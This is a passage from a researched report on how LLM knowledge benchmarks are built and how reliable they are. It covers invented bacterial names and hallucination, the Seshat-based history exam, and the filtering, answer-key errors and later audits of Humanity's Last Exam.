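No correct answer exists for an invented species, so the hallucination rate is the share of names for which the model does not abstain. The rate depends heavily on whether the reply "limited" counts as a hallucination. Münch and colleagues counted it, which gave rates from 0.5% to 92%. Counting only "moderate" and "extensive" would have given the worst models a rate of about 65%. A reply of "limited" for *Mycobacterium ferrum* may reflect an invented species or real information about the genus *Mycobacterium*. The website therefore also gives a score with partial credit, awarding three points for "NA", two for "limited", one for "moderate" and none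 for "extensive".

### The same models on real species

For comparison, the team asked 22 of the models to rate their knowledge of 3,884 real species. The team chose species with well-documented traits rather than rare ones resembling the invented names, so the two sets were not matched. Nobody knows how much a model should know about each species, so the team compared the ratings with the number of Google results for each name, such as 118 million for *Escherichia coli* and four for *Qipengyuania xiamenensis*.

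GPT-4's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the Google counts, where 1 would mean that both put the species in exactly the same order. The correlation for GPT-4o-mini was 0.36. GPT-4o-mini rated its knowledge as extensive for 1,391 species, compared with 111 for GPT-4.

But GPT-4 and GPT-5-nano also answered "NA" for about twice as many real species as the other models. Some of GPT-5-nano's success with invented names may therefore come from a general tendency to answer "NA". Its "NA" answers for real species may be accurate, since a small model probably has no information about many real bacteria, but the results for invented names alone can't show whether they are.

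In a separate test of factual knowledge, 31 models had to state ten traits of each real species, such as its shape or whether it forms spores, and could not abstain. Münch and colleagues used *balanced accuracy*, which averages the scores for each possible answer so that a model can't do well by always choosing the most common one. The models averaged 90% on spore formation but only 53% on whether a species forms biofilms (layers of cells stuck to a surface), where guessing would give 50%.

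The models were more accurate on species they claimed to know better. Balanced accuracy was 72.6% when they rated their knowledge of a species as "limited", 76.2% for "moderate" and 79.7% for "extensive". This is better evidence of calibration than the invented names provide, but the ratings are coarse, since accuracy differed by only about seven percentage points between "limited" and "extensive".

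### How the question changes the result

Asking a model whether it knows a species hints that the answer may be no. Someone who has come across a false name is more likely to ask where the species lives, which gives no such hint. Jung and Gonen (2026) tested the effect of such differences in wording in *PhantomBench*, using 62,411 invented terms from medicine, science, law and other fields. Their software recombined parts of real terms to make new ones, such as "levamisole dermatitis", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents.

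Six small open models failed to abstain in 16% of replies when asked whether a term existed and in 33% when asked what it meant. Newer models have the same weakness. On a sample of about a thousand terms, Gemini 3.6 Flash failed to abstain 6% of the time when asked whether a term existed and 42% of the time when asked what it meant. The low rates that Münch's team found for the best models may therefore underestimate how often those models would describe an invented bacterium to someone who assumed it was real.

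A model that abstains can still give false information in the same reply. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies in which a model abstained and found false claims about related matters in 11 of them. When asked about an invented "Delta Air train crash", Mistral 7B wrote that this was not a widely known incident, then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport. A marking program that records only whether the model abstained would miss these false claims.

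A later web search suggested that 4.6% of the PhantomBench terms checked did exist, although removing them did not change the findings. For bacteria, researchers can settle most such cases by checking the LPSN register instead of searching billions of documents.

### Why rare facts are harder to decline

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) compares invented things directly with rare real ones. It is mainly a test of long conversations about law, medicine, research and programming. Claude Opus 4.5 had an average error rate of 60% without web search and 30% with it, mostly for claims that its cited sources did not support. The team added 350 short questions, fifty in each of seven categories, to find out when models abstain.

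Two of these categories covered real but little-known artworks and research papers with fewer than fifty citations. Two more used the same question templates for invented artworks and papers. For a paper, the model might have to give the authors, their institution, the year, the journal or the DOI (a permanent identifier). For an artwork, it might have to name the artist or the material.

In both art and research, models abstained more often on invented items and made more errors on real ones. Fan, Delsad and colleagues suggest that an obscure real title often has a faint trace in the training text, while an invented one has no consistent trace. The faint trace makes the item seem familiar without supplying the answer, and the model has learned to guess because guesses are sometimes right.

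This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not test it. The invented titles may also have been easier to recognise as inventions. "Fragments of the Lost Meridian", for example, sounds much more like a made-up artwork than the real "Surface 6". With fifty questions per category, each score has a margin of error of up to 14 points, so only large gaps are reliable. The DOI questions are an odd measure of knowledge, since a specialist who knew the paper well would probably have to look up the number.

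Jung and Gonen seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that invented terms can stand in for rare real ones. They compared eight models across four kinds of question and two sets of terms. Abstention rates on invented terms had a correlation of 0.78 with those on rare terms, but only 0.31 with those on common terms.

The two findings are compatible. Suppose three models decline 60%, 75% and 90% of questions about invented species, but only 20%, 35% and 50% of those about rare real ones. The correlation between the two rates is perfect, yet every model declines far less often when the species is real. Invented names can help predict which models are more cautious about rare facts, but they don't measure how often those models get the facts wrong. Jung and Gonen recorded only whether the models abstained on real terms, not whether their answers were correct.

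### Measuring knowledge and restraint together

A program can invent thousands of names, check them against LPSN and sort the model's replies into abstentions and answers. A bacteriologist would need to look only at a sample, to confirm that the names are convincing and the replies are sorted correctly. But a model that declined every question would get a perfect score on invented names.

Testing both abilities also requires rare real species, with a recorded answer for each. The table shows how four imaginary models might do on 100 real species and 100 invented ones.

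| Model's behaviour | Real: correct | Real: wrong | Real: declined | Invented: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Answers everything | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Spots inventions but guesses about real species | 40 | 50 | 10 | 95 |
| Usually declines when it doesn't know | 40 | 5 | 55 | 95 |

Results on the invented names don't distinguish the last two models, and accuracy on the real species doesn't distinguish the last three. Those three differ clearly in their hallucination rates on the real species, which are 100%, 83% and 8%.

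Invented names are still useful for checking whether a model is guessing from the genus. Münch and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet assigned *Brucella cytisi*, which belongs in the lowest laboratory safety category, to a category for dangerous microbes. They think the model was misled by pathogenic species in *Brucella*, the genus to which biologists had only recently moved *B. cytisi*. For other species, guessing from the genus often gives the right answer. If a model gives the same trait for a real species and an invented one in the same genus, its correct answer about the real species is weak evidence that it knows that species.

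The epithet can reveal an answer too. Anyone with a little Latin could guess from its name that *Chryseobacterium ginsengisoli* came from soil around ginseng roots. Asking what year biologists first described it (2013) would test memory better. Questions about invented species should have the same wording, and all the instructions should allow "I don't know" without hinting that some names are false.

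New species could provide a third group of questions. If biologists first described a species after a model's training ended, the model can't have learned about it and should decline to answer, even though the name is real and a bacteriologist could look up the answer. Test makers would have to use the date of the earliest paper or preprint, because a name in the October 2026 validation list may have been in print for years.

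## The Seshat databank: historians' coded judgements as an exam

Bacterial names can be checked against an official register, but historians have no register that settles whether a Bronze Age state had professional officers, or whether a Chinese king of 1200 BC thought his gods cared about morality. They have to judge from the evidence that survives, and the Seshat Global History Databank stores their conclusions as short codes. In 2024 a team that included Peter Turchin, one of Seshat's founders, turned about 36,000 of these codes into an exam for language models.

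### What an entry contains

Seshat's basic unit is the *polity*, a political community of any size from a small chiefdom to an empire. According to Seshat's *How we work*, the researchers divided their selection among ten world regions. In each region they chose one area where complex society arose early (such as Egypt), one where it arose late (such as the Ghanaian coast) and one in between, then listed the polities that had occupied each area. The resulting sample is varied but not random, so a model's score on it doesn't estimate the model's knowledge of past societies in general.

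For each polity, research assistants work through a codebook of variables, such as whether it had writing or a formal legal code. They read scholarly publications, enter a code, explain it in a paragraph and cite a source. More than a hundred historians, archaeologists and other specialists advise on the codebook, help with difficult entries and review the results. A board of senior researchers checks the entries again before the project uses them in a publication. The project's policy is to record disagreements between specialists.

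*Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, by Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, presents the exam and gives examples of four of the codes.

| Code | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Evidence shows that the polity had the feature | A library in the Fatimid Caliphate, which built one in 1005 |
| Inferred present | Only indirect evidence, pointing to presence | Battle axes in Magadha, based on a later account of north Indian infantry |
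| Inferred absent | Only indirect evidence, pointing to absence | Spear-throwers in Bronze Age Yemen, where rock art of warriors doesn't show them |
| Absent | Evidence shows that the polity lacked the feature | Written fiction around 7500 BC, long before the first cities |
| Unknown | Nobody can tell | Not used in the exam |

Seshat now stores the answer separately from the coder's confidence in it, with tags such as "confident" and "inferred". A test could therefore give one mark for knowing whether a feature was present and another for knowing how strong the evidence is, whereas the 2024 exam combined the two.

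### From entries to questions

Each question names a feature, a polity and a range of dates, and asks which of the exam's four codes applies. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM*, a page that lists the results by model, there are 36,577 questions covering 383 variables and over 600 polities.

In August 2024 Hauser and colleagues put the questions to seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. They told each model that it was a history expert, showed it four worked examples on the same topic, and asked for a short summary of the evidence before the answer. The instructions required an answer even when the model was unsure, and the team left out entries coded "unknown", so the exam can't show whether a model can identify gaps in its own knowledge or in historians' knowledge.

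The published instructions also contradict themselves. The general part defines B as "absent", but in the questions B means "inferred present" and D means "absent". A model that followed the general part would lose marks even when its judgement was right. The worked examples give the letters the same meanings as the questions do, which probably reduced such errors, but the paper doesn't report how often models confused the two sets of meanings.

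### Balanced accuracy

The correct answer is "present" for 47% of the questions, "absent" for 20%, "inferred absent" for 17% and "inferred present" for 16%. A program that always answered "present" would therefore get 47% right without knowing any history. To remove this advantage, Hauser and colleagues used balanced accuracy, as Münch and colleagues did for bacterial traits. Here it is the average of the shares answered correctly in the four groups:

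balanced accuracy = (share correct for "present" + share for "inferred present" + share for "inferred absent" + share for "absent") / 4

Suppose an exam has 100 questions in the same proportions. The program that always answers "present" gets all 47 "present" questions right and all the others wrong, so its balanced accuracy is (100% + 0% + 0% + 0%) / 4, or 25%. Random guessing also averages 25%. Now suppose a model gets 38 of the 47 "present" questions right, 4 of the 16 "inferred present", 3 of the 17 "inferred absent" and 10 of the 20 "absent". Its ordinary accuracy is 55%, but its balanced accuracy is (81% + 25% + 18% + 50%) / 4, or about 43%.

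This method has a drawback when the answers are matters of judgement. Inferred entries make up a third of the questions but half of the score, so the entries with the weakest evidence count the most per question.

### The 2024 results

GPT-4 Turbo had the highest balanced accuracy, at 46.0%, although one passage in the paper gives 43.8%. In the table, the "two answers" column shows scores when only presence and absence count, and the ordinary accuracy figures come from Stanford AIMS Lab.

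| Model | Balanced accuracy, four answers | Balanced accuracy, two answers | Ordinary accuracy, four answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 46.0% | 60.0% | 53.0% |
| GPT-4o | 44.7% | 63.2% | 50.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40.8% | 62.6% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 39.5% | 62.6% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39.0% | 60.2% | 48.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.6% | 57.9% | 44.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.6% | 57.6% | 38.9% |
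| Always "present" | 25% | 50% | 47% |

Llama 3.1 70B has the highest ordinary accuracy, but GPT-4o leads when only presence and absence count. Two models have lower ordinary accuracy than a program that always answers "present".

#### Older periods were easier

| Period | Entries | GPT-4 Turbo | Average of all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8000–6000 BC | 349 | 55.3% | 45.1% |
| 3500–3000 BC | 464 | 53.5% | 45.0% |
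| 1500–1000 BC | 1,830 | 52.5% | 42.6% |
| AD 1–500 | 3,570 | 45.5% | 40.4% |
| AD 1000–1500 | 7,343 | 43.8% | 38.5% |
| AD 1500–2000 | 6,604 | 38.7% | 35.7% |

This seems to contradict the usual pattern of long-tail knowledge, since people have written far more about the eighteenth century than about 7000 BC. Hauser and colleagues suggest that models handle the limited knowledge of early periods well but do worse with the complexity of later ones. Deduction may explain much of the difference. A model whose training data never mentioned a particular Neolithic village can still deduce that the village had no novels or postal service, much as a model can often guess a plant's family from its genus. Balanced accuracy adjusts for how common an answer is, but not for how easy it is to deduce.

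The chance baseline also varies between periods. For the 34 entries from before 8000 BC, three models scored exactly 33.3%. A program that always gave the same answer would get that score if only three of the four possible answers occurred in those entries.

#### Differences between regions

GPT-4 Turbo did best on Latin America (49.2%) and worst on Oceania (38.0%) and sub-Saharan Africa (42.6%). Its score for Europe, 44.4%, ranked sixth of the eight regions. In Complexity Science Hub's *Can ChatGPT Pass a PhD-Level History Test?*, Turchin says that models are much more limited when they judge societies outside North America and Western Europe. The low scores for Oceania and sub-Saharan Africa fit that view, but the scores for Latin America and most of Asia don't.

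Differences within regions were larger. GPT-4 Turbo scored 54.1% on Susiana, in south-western Iran, but 25.2% on the Ghanaian coast, no better than chance. GPT-4o scored 39.2% on the same Ghanaian entries. The team didn't adjust for the areas' different mixes of periods and topics, so the scores don't isolate the effect of geography. GPT-4 Turbo's scores also differed by topic, with 50.1% on legal systems and 38.6% on social mobility.

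### When a wrong answer is defensible

A model might know that a polity had a feature but disagree with Seshat about whether the evidence is direct. Hauser and colleagues don't report separate scores for directly attested and inferred entries. The closest comparison is their two-answer score, which they say uses only the "present" and "absent" categories. It's unclear whether they merged the inferred entries into these categories or dropped them. Either way, the best score was 63.2%, compared with 50% for chance, so disagreement about the type of evidence can't explain most of the errors. It does appear to have affected GPT-4o, which chose the "inferred" answers unusually often and overtook GPT-4 Turbo on the two-answer score.

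The distinction between "absent" and "inferred absent" can be fine. Two of the worked examples concern Jenne-jeno, an ancient settlement in what is now Mali, and both cite the lack of evidence for social ranking or authoritarian institutions there. The correct answer is "inferred absent" for debt relief in AD 50–399 and "absent" for local administrators in the preceding period, though a historian could defend either answer in both cases.

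Other codes depend on how the coder understood the variable. One question is whether mutilation was part of the cults and rituals of Japan in 1568–1603. The keyed answer is "present", because Japanese forces collected so many ears from Korean and Chinese casualties that they built a mound of them near a great Buddha. A model that classed this as taking war trophies rather than as ritual would be marked wrong, though its answer would be reasonable.

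Hauser and colleagues conclude that the models fall short of expert knowledge, but no historians took the exam. A specialist in Roman law might do badly on Polynesian warfare, and two specialists in the same society might choose different codes. Without historians' scores, nobody knows how far 46% is below expert performance. Hauser and colleagues say that a human comparison would be valuable.

Specialists had reviewed 14,000 of the 36,000 entries. Research assistants had coded the other 22,000 under supervision, and the team expects review to change fewer than 5% of them. The released data show which entries specialists have reviewed, so a later study could score the two groups separately with little extra work.

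### What historians object to

The most detailed criticism of Seshat's data comes from scholars connected with a rival project, the Database of Religious History. They were responding to a 2019 *Nature* article in which Seshat researchers argued that belief in gods who enforce morality appeared only after societies had become large and complex. In *Historians Respond to Whitehouse et al. (2019)*, Slingerland, Monroe and colleagues compared Seshat's codes on religion and ritual for twelve Chinese polities with those in their own database and found that fewer than a third agreed.

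Slingerland and colleagues also questioned how much specialists had been involved. They found no named expert reviewer for 63% of the polities in the data behind the article. Seshat credited one scholar with checking 49 polities, but she told them she had taken no part. The project had recorded disagreement between experts in only 1.1% of the data. The critics think this is because assistants usually consulted a single expert or publication, not because experts really agreed.

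Their other main complaint was "data pasting", in which a research assistant copies a code and its justification from one polity to later ones in the same area. In the Yellow River valley, 16 separate observations supported 110 codes. One expert's remark about ritual under the Shang dynasty was the basis for codes covering almost 3,000 years, down to the end of the Ming.

Copying leaves an exam with fewer independent questions. Hauser and colleagues give their overall scores a margin of error of about half a percentage point, but they ask about 60 questions per polity. If answers about the same polity have a correlation of only 0.05, the true margin is about twice as wide.

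The Seshat team rejected the criticisms. Its formal reply, *A New Era in the Study of Global History Is Born*, in a journal issue dated 2018 that appeared later, attributes them to misunderstandings or misrepresentations of the team's methods. In *they call it coding errors*, Turchin defends in detail one of the disputed Chinese codes, which records that the late Shang had no moralising high god. The code follows the historian Robert Eno, who found no sign in oracle-bone inscriptions that the god Di rewarded good conduct. Two other eminent scholars had given the opposite answer in the rival database. Turchin argues that a difference between databases isn't automatically an error in Seshat, and that one of the rival entries gives a single unexplained "yes" for the whole of 1750–850 BC.

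Turchin's defence of that code is reasonable, but it doesn't address the complaints about copying and reviewers. It also shows that the entry would make a poor exam question, because a model that answered "present" would be marked wrong even though two leading specialists support that answer.

A separate criticism led to the article's retraction. Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021) showed in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods* that 61% of the data points on moralising gods were missing and that the researchers had treated them as "absent". The result reversed without that step. The Seshat team later published a corrected analysis, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, and reported that its main findings had not significantly changed.

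These disputes don't translate directly into an error rate for the exam. The exam omits "unknown" entries, and many of the disputed Chinese codes were "unknown". But an "unknown" can later become an "absent", as Turchin expected to happen to an entry on the Valley of Oaxaca in Mexico. The critics also examined an earlier version of the data and mostly looked at religion and ritual, which account for about 31% of the exam's questions. An independent review of a random sample of the exam's entries would give a much better estimate, provided it also recorded answers that specialists consider defensible.

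### Later history tests

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published results on this exam for newer models. The team said it looked forward to testing OpenAI's o3, but Stanford AIMS Lab still lists only the original seven models. The 46% is a 2024 model's score, so it is weak evidence of how current models would do. The questions and answers have been public since January 2025, so a high score today could partly reflect training on them.

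Newer tests use other kinds of questions. *On Path to Multimodal Historical Reasoning* presents 414 reviewed questions at several levels of difficulty. *Lost in Historical Time?* (2026) uses open-ended questions from Poland's school-leaving exam and compares models' scores with the distribution of human scores. The Seshat exam has no such comparison.

*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026) describes a test for language models based on China's imperial examinations. About twenty history professors and doctoral students also took the test, some from memory and others with access to sources. The best models were competitive at historical reasoning and at writing the policy essays the examinations required. They were far behind the historians with sources at explaining terms and answering factual questions. But sources help most with these tasks, so the gap doesn't show that the models remember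 less than historians do.

*Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (Hutchinson, 2026) compared five history tests and found that models scored much lower on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones, and much lower on global history than on Western history. It concludes that historical reasoning is beyond current models. The paper dates from November 2025, however, and *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey published in June 2026, reports that nobody had systematically tested dedicated reasoning models on historical tasks.

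## Humanity's Last Exam: questions written by specialists for prizes

Peter Turchin, Jakob Hauser and several other members of the Seshat team also contributed to Humanity's Last Exam, a test of language models that covers more than a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training models, created the test. They asked specialists to write new questions, rather than taking them from an existing database, and offered prizes for the best. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly 1,000 people from 50 countries contributed.

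The exam has 2,500 public questions, of which 41% are in mathematics and 9%, or about 225, are in the humanities and social sciences. The overall score therefore mostly reflects reasoning in mathematics and science, and is a poor guide to what a model knows about rare facts. But some questions come from fields so small that hardly anyone could check the answers.

### Three questions from small fields

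Three such questions appear as samples in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the paper that the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the contributors published in *Nature*. One, from a contributor at Merton College, Oxford, asks for a translation of a line on a Roman tombstone, transliterated into Latin letters. The line is in Palmyrene, the Aramaic dialect of the Syrian city of Palmyra. The stone, from South Shields in northern England, commemorates a woman called Regina. The standard collection, *The Roman Inscriptions of Britain*, prints a translation, so a reviewer who recognised the stone could look up the answer.

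Another question is about a small oval bone that hummingbirds have on each side of the tail, in the sheet of tissue that attaches one of the tail muscles. The answer is the number of paired tendons the bone supports, so a program can easily mark it. To check the answer key, somebody has to dissect a hummingbird or find a publication by someone who has.

The last question gives the Hebrew text of Psalm 104:7 and asks for every closed syllable, meaning one that ends in a consonant sound. The answer has to follow the latest research on the Tiberian tradition, a medieval way of pronouncing the Hebrew Bible, and the question names four scholars who work on it. Naming them makes the question fairer, as naming a checklist does in taxonomy. But the four might disagree about a syllable, and "the latest research" will refer to different work in ten years. Even a specialist would have to work through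 the whole verse to confirm the answer.

### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the fifty best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question they accepted could also become a co-author of the paper, which many academics would probably value more than $500.

Contributors submitted each question with its answer and a detailed explanation. Software then tested the question on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1. A short-answer question went forward only if every model got it wrong. On multiple-choice questions, the models had to do worse on average than random guessing. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this screening.

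Those questions went to reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, mainly to help its author improve it. About 6,000 candidates remained. In the second round, the organisers and reviewers they had trained chose the final questions. They kept some of these as a held-out set.

Phan and colleagues reported that the first public version, released in January 2025, had 3,000 questions. The organisers then ran a bug bounty, a scheme that rewards people for reporting errors, and consulted a question's author about a report when necessary. They also looked for questions that a web search could answer. If a model got a question right only with search, a person examined the question, and the organisers removed it if the answer was easy to find. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, says the organisers replaced some of the removed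 questions with others from a reserve pool.

### What reviewers could leave unchecked

Reviewers did not have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes. The rule is understandable, since there were 13,000 submissions and many were highly specialised. But five minutes is often only enough to judge whether a question is clear and looks difficult. An ornithologist could see that the hummingbird question is precise and has a numerical answer, but would have to take the number on trust unless they already knew that muscle.

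The search check made matters worse by removing questions whose answers were easy to find online, which are the ones a reviewer could have verified within five minutes. Many questions drawn from a coin catalogue or a register of bacterial names would fail the check because their answers are easy to look up. The organisers wanted to measure what models know or can work out, not how well they search, but they could have achieved much the same by turning search off during the test. Removing searchable questions does protect the exam when someone runs it with search on, but it also leaves an answer key that few people can check.

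The prizes didn't encourage accuracy much either, because they rewarded questions that beat the models and impressed the organisers. If a contributor's own answer was wrong, every model would usually "fail" the question.

### The effect of keeping only questions that models fail

According to the *Nature* paper, the models' low scores are partly a result of how the organisers chose the questions. Suppose a field consists of 100 facts, and models A and B each know 60 of them, including 40 that both know. If a test maker uses model A to filter out the facts it knows, 40 remain. Model A then scores 0%, while B, which knows 20 of the 40, scores 50%. The filter alone creates this gap, since both models know the same number of facts about the field.

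The exam's questions were chosen after looking at models' replies, so it is unsuitable for estimating how much of a field a model knows. A random sample from a catalogue avoids this problem.

The models used as filters still answered a few of the final questions correctly. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so some may be able to answer a question that they all got wrong once. Contributors could also revise a question and try again. When a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, the guidelines encouraged contributors to change details such as the number of options. The *Nature* paper warns that small differences between scores near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

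The filter also favours facts with surprising answers. A model with no information about a particular coin can still guess, usually correctly, that the portrait on it is the reigning emperor's. The filter would have removed a question with that answer. Most facts in any catalogue are similarly unremarkable, and a test of the whole field should also measure a model's accuracy on them.

#### Apparent overconfidence

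Filtering distorts the measurement of calibration too. In the exam, each model states its confidence in its answer, from 0% to 100%. Researchers group the answers by confidence and compare the average confidence in each group (*s*) with the share of correct answers (*a*). If *n* is the number of answers in the group and *N* the total, then

calibration error = √( sum over all groups of (*n* / *N*) × (*a* − *s*)² )

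A model that always states 90% confidence but is right only 10% of the time has a calibration error of 80 points. The *Nature* paper reports these results:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 88 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 |

The organisers conclude that models often answer confidently when a question is beyond their ability. That may be true, but the first four rows are weak evidence for it, because the organisers used those models to filter the questions. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 100 questions with 80% confidence and gets 80 right. If the filter keeps only the 20 it got wrong, the model will appear 80% confident and never correct. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 are more informative because the organisers didn't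 use either model to filter the questions, though both probably share many weaknesses with the models they did use.

#### How the filter concentrates wrong answers

Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, and the answer key is wrong for 50 of them. If the models answer 70% of the other 950 correctly, the filter removes those and leaves 285. It also keeps nearly all of the 50 faulty questions, because a model that answers one of them correctly is marked wrong. The share of faulty questions therefore rises from 5% of the submissions to about 15% of the remaining questions (50 out of 335).

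Better models make the problem worse. If they answer 90% of the sound questions, only 95 sound questions survive, and 34% of all surviving questions are faulty. A test maker who wants questions that the best models of late 2026 can't answer therefore needs to check them much more carefully than the organisers needed to in 2024.

### Audits of the answers

The organisers audited two samples of about 200 questions each. Students from leading American universities tried to solve the questions in full, and the organisers discussed any apparent errors with them and the question writers until they agreed. The first audit revealed common faults, such as answers that depended on rounding, and the organisers removed or revised other questions with the same faults. After the second audit, the organisers estimated an expert disagreement rate of 15.4%. If the sample was random, the margin of error is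 about five percentage points.

The estimate is probably least reliable for small fields. A student who can't read Palmyrene can't tell whether a translation from it is wrong, so the audit was more likely to catch a mistake in algebra than one in epigraphy.

The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory that develops AI for science, found more errors. FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI to compare the exam's answers with published research. It judged about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers to be wrong or misleading, and released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

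The organisers then had several experts review questions in biology, chemistry and health, and found a disagreement rate of about 18%. If one expert's objection had been enough to reject an answer, the rate would have been 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure.

A team of physicists (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) needed physics problems with reliable answers for *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, a study of how well one model can spot errors in another's reasoning. They read 99 questions from the exam and found 16 with a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. Yeadon had contributed to the exam himself, and the team reported the errors to the organisers.

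| Review | Subjects | Answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' second audit | Whole exam | 15.4% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Physics | 16% |
| Organisers' review by several experts | Biology, chemistry and health | About 18% |
| The same review, counting any single objection | Biology, chemistry and health | 25% |
| FutureHouse | Biology and chemistry | About 29% |

These reviews covered different questions and used different rules, so the table doesn't rank the subjects by error rate. But even the lowest error rate is high for a test on which leading models are often only a few percentage points apart.

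Some disputed questions have more than one defensible answer. Yeadon and colleagues describe a question about metal fatigue that requires an assumption about the maximum number of loading cycles. The answer key is based on ten million, but one million is equally standard, so a model that uses one million is marked wrong despite making no error. The team dropped other questions that described imaginary universes with different laws of physics, because the rules were too loose to determine a single answer.

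#### The organisers' reply

Phan and colleagues give several reasons why outside reviewers might reject a correct answer. In some cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that confirmed the answer and that the others had missed. This is a good reason to use more than one reviewer. But a lone objector may also be the only person who knows the paper that contradicts the answer. Counting votes doesn't settle either case, so the reviewers need to show each other their evidence.

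They also say that some answers come from the contributors' own research experience and are difficult to confirm in the literature. The organisers wanted such questions to test knowledge that is not readily available online. That may explain why a search of published research fails to support an answer, but not why published research would contradict it. Such questions are also a problem for a closed-book test, because a model can't have learned a fact that nobody has written down and can only deduce the answer or guess. If the contributor is mistaken, no one else may be able to notice the error.

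Their other explanation is that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. A reviewer who looks for a source that proves the answer may reject it, even though the other options are clearly worse. This is a reasonable defence of those questions, but most of the exam isn't multiple-choice.

### HLE-Verified: 689 answers left uncertain

The most extensive attempt to correct the exam comes from the Qwen team, which develops language models at the Chinese company Alibaba. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined all 2,500 questions and sorted them into three groups.

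| Result | Questions | Share of exam |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed without changes | 668 | 27% |
| Repaired and checked again | 1,143 | 46% |
| Left uncertain | 689 | 28% |

For each question, outside experts judged the wording, the answer and the author's explanation. Several models also attempted it eight times, and the team re-examined the question if their answers differed greatly from the key. Alibaba's reviewers then made the final decision. They confirmed a question only if they had positive evidence that it was sound, so the exam contains other good questions besides the 668 they confirmed.

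When a question seemed fixable, two teams of experts separately proposed corrections, and an internal expert chose between them or combined them. One medical question described a patient with complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most of the eye's movements. The answer key placed the damage in the reticular formation, a network that runs through the brainstem. The reviewers changed the answer to the midbrain, which contains the nerve's nucleus. Many doctors could check that correction, but very few people could check the number of tendons attached to a bone in a hummingbird's tail.

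#### How much the repairs changed

Fewer than 1,143 questions caused models to be scored unfairly, because many repairs changed only the author's explanation, which isn't used in scoring. Zhai and colleagues therefore reported separate results for the questions whose wording or answer they had changed. They used only questions without pictures.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
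|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The table makes it possible to estimate how many questions had a change that mattered. Gemini 3 Pro gained 7.8 points on the whole set and 29.9 on the changed questions. If its score on the others stayed the same, the changed questions are about 26% of the total (7.8 / 29.9), and the results for most other models give a similar figure. That share is well above the organisers' disagreement rate of 15.4%, but it isn't an error rate for the answer key, because it includes corrections to notation and wording.

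The corrections did not change the order of these six models, but they did reduce apparent overconfidence. GPT-5.2's calibration error on the changed questions fell from 63 to 28, so much of what looked like overconfidence on those questions came from faults in the exam.

After the repairs, every model did better on the changed questions than on the exam as a whole. One explanation is that the filter let in easy questions with wrong answers in the key, because every model "failed" them. Those questions would become easy again once somebody corrected the key. But the repair process could also have raised the scores. Zhai and colleagues used models to suggest repairs and showed those models earlier models' replies. Although experts made the final choice, this may have pulled some answers towards what models tended to say. Specialists who had not seen the models' replies could recheck a random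 sample of the repairs to find out how often this happened.

#### Why humanities questions stayed uncertain

Zhai and colleagues attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. They chose these five fields because independent experts can reproduce an answer and agree on whether it is correct. Their own experts had trained in the same fields. When a question came from a subject where correctness was harder to establish, they left it uncertain.

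The results for questions that had not passed the first check reflect this choice. In mathematics, the reviewers found 60% of the answers valid and 37% wrong, and were rarely undecided. In the humanities and social sciences, they found fewer than 30% valid and were uncertain about most of the rest. They marked roughly three-quarters of the explanations in these subjects as uncertain and hardly any as definitely wrong.

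The humanities questions are not necessarily worse, but they are harder to check without specialist knowledge. A mathematician can often find the mistake in a solution to an unfamiliar problem by working through it. But nobody can work out what a Palmyrene word means without a dictionary or knowledge of related languages, and general intelligence is little help with a question about a hummingbird's tail. If no one on the review team has the right knowledge, the team can't tell a correct answer from an incorrect one.

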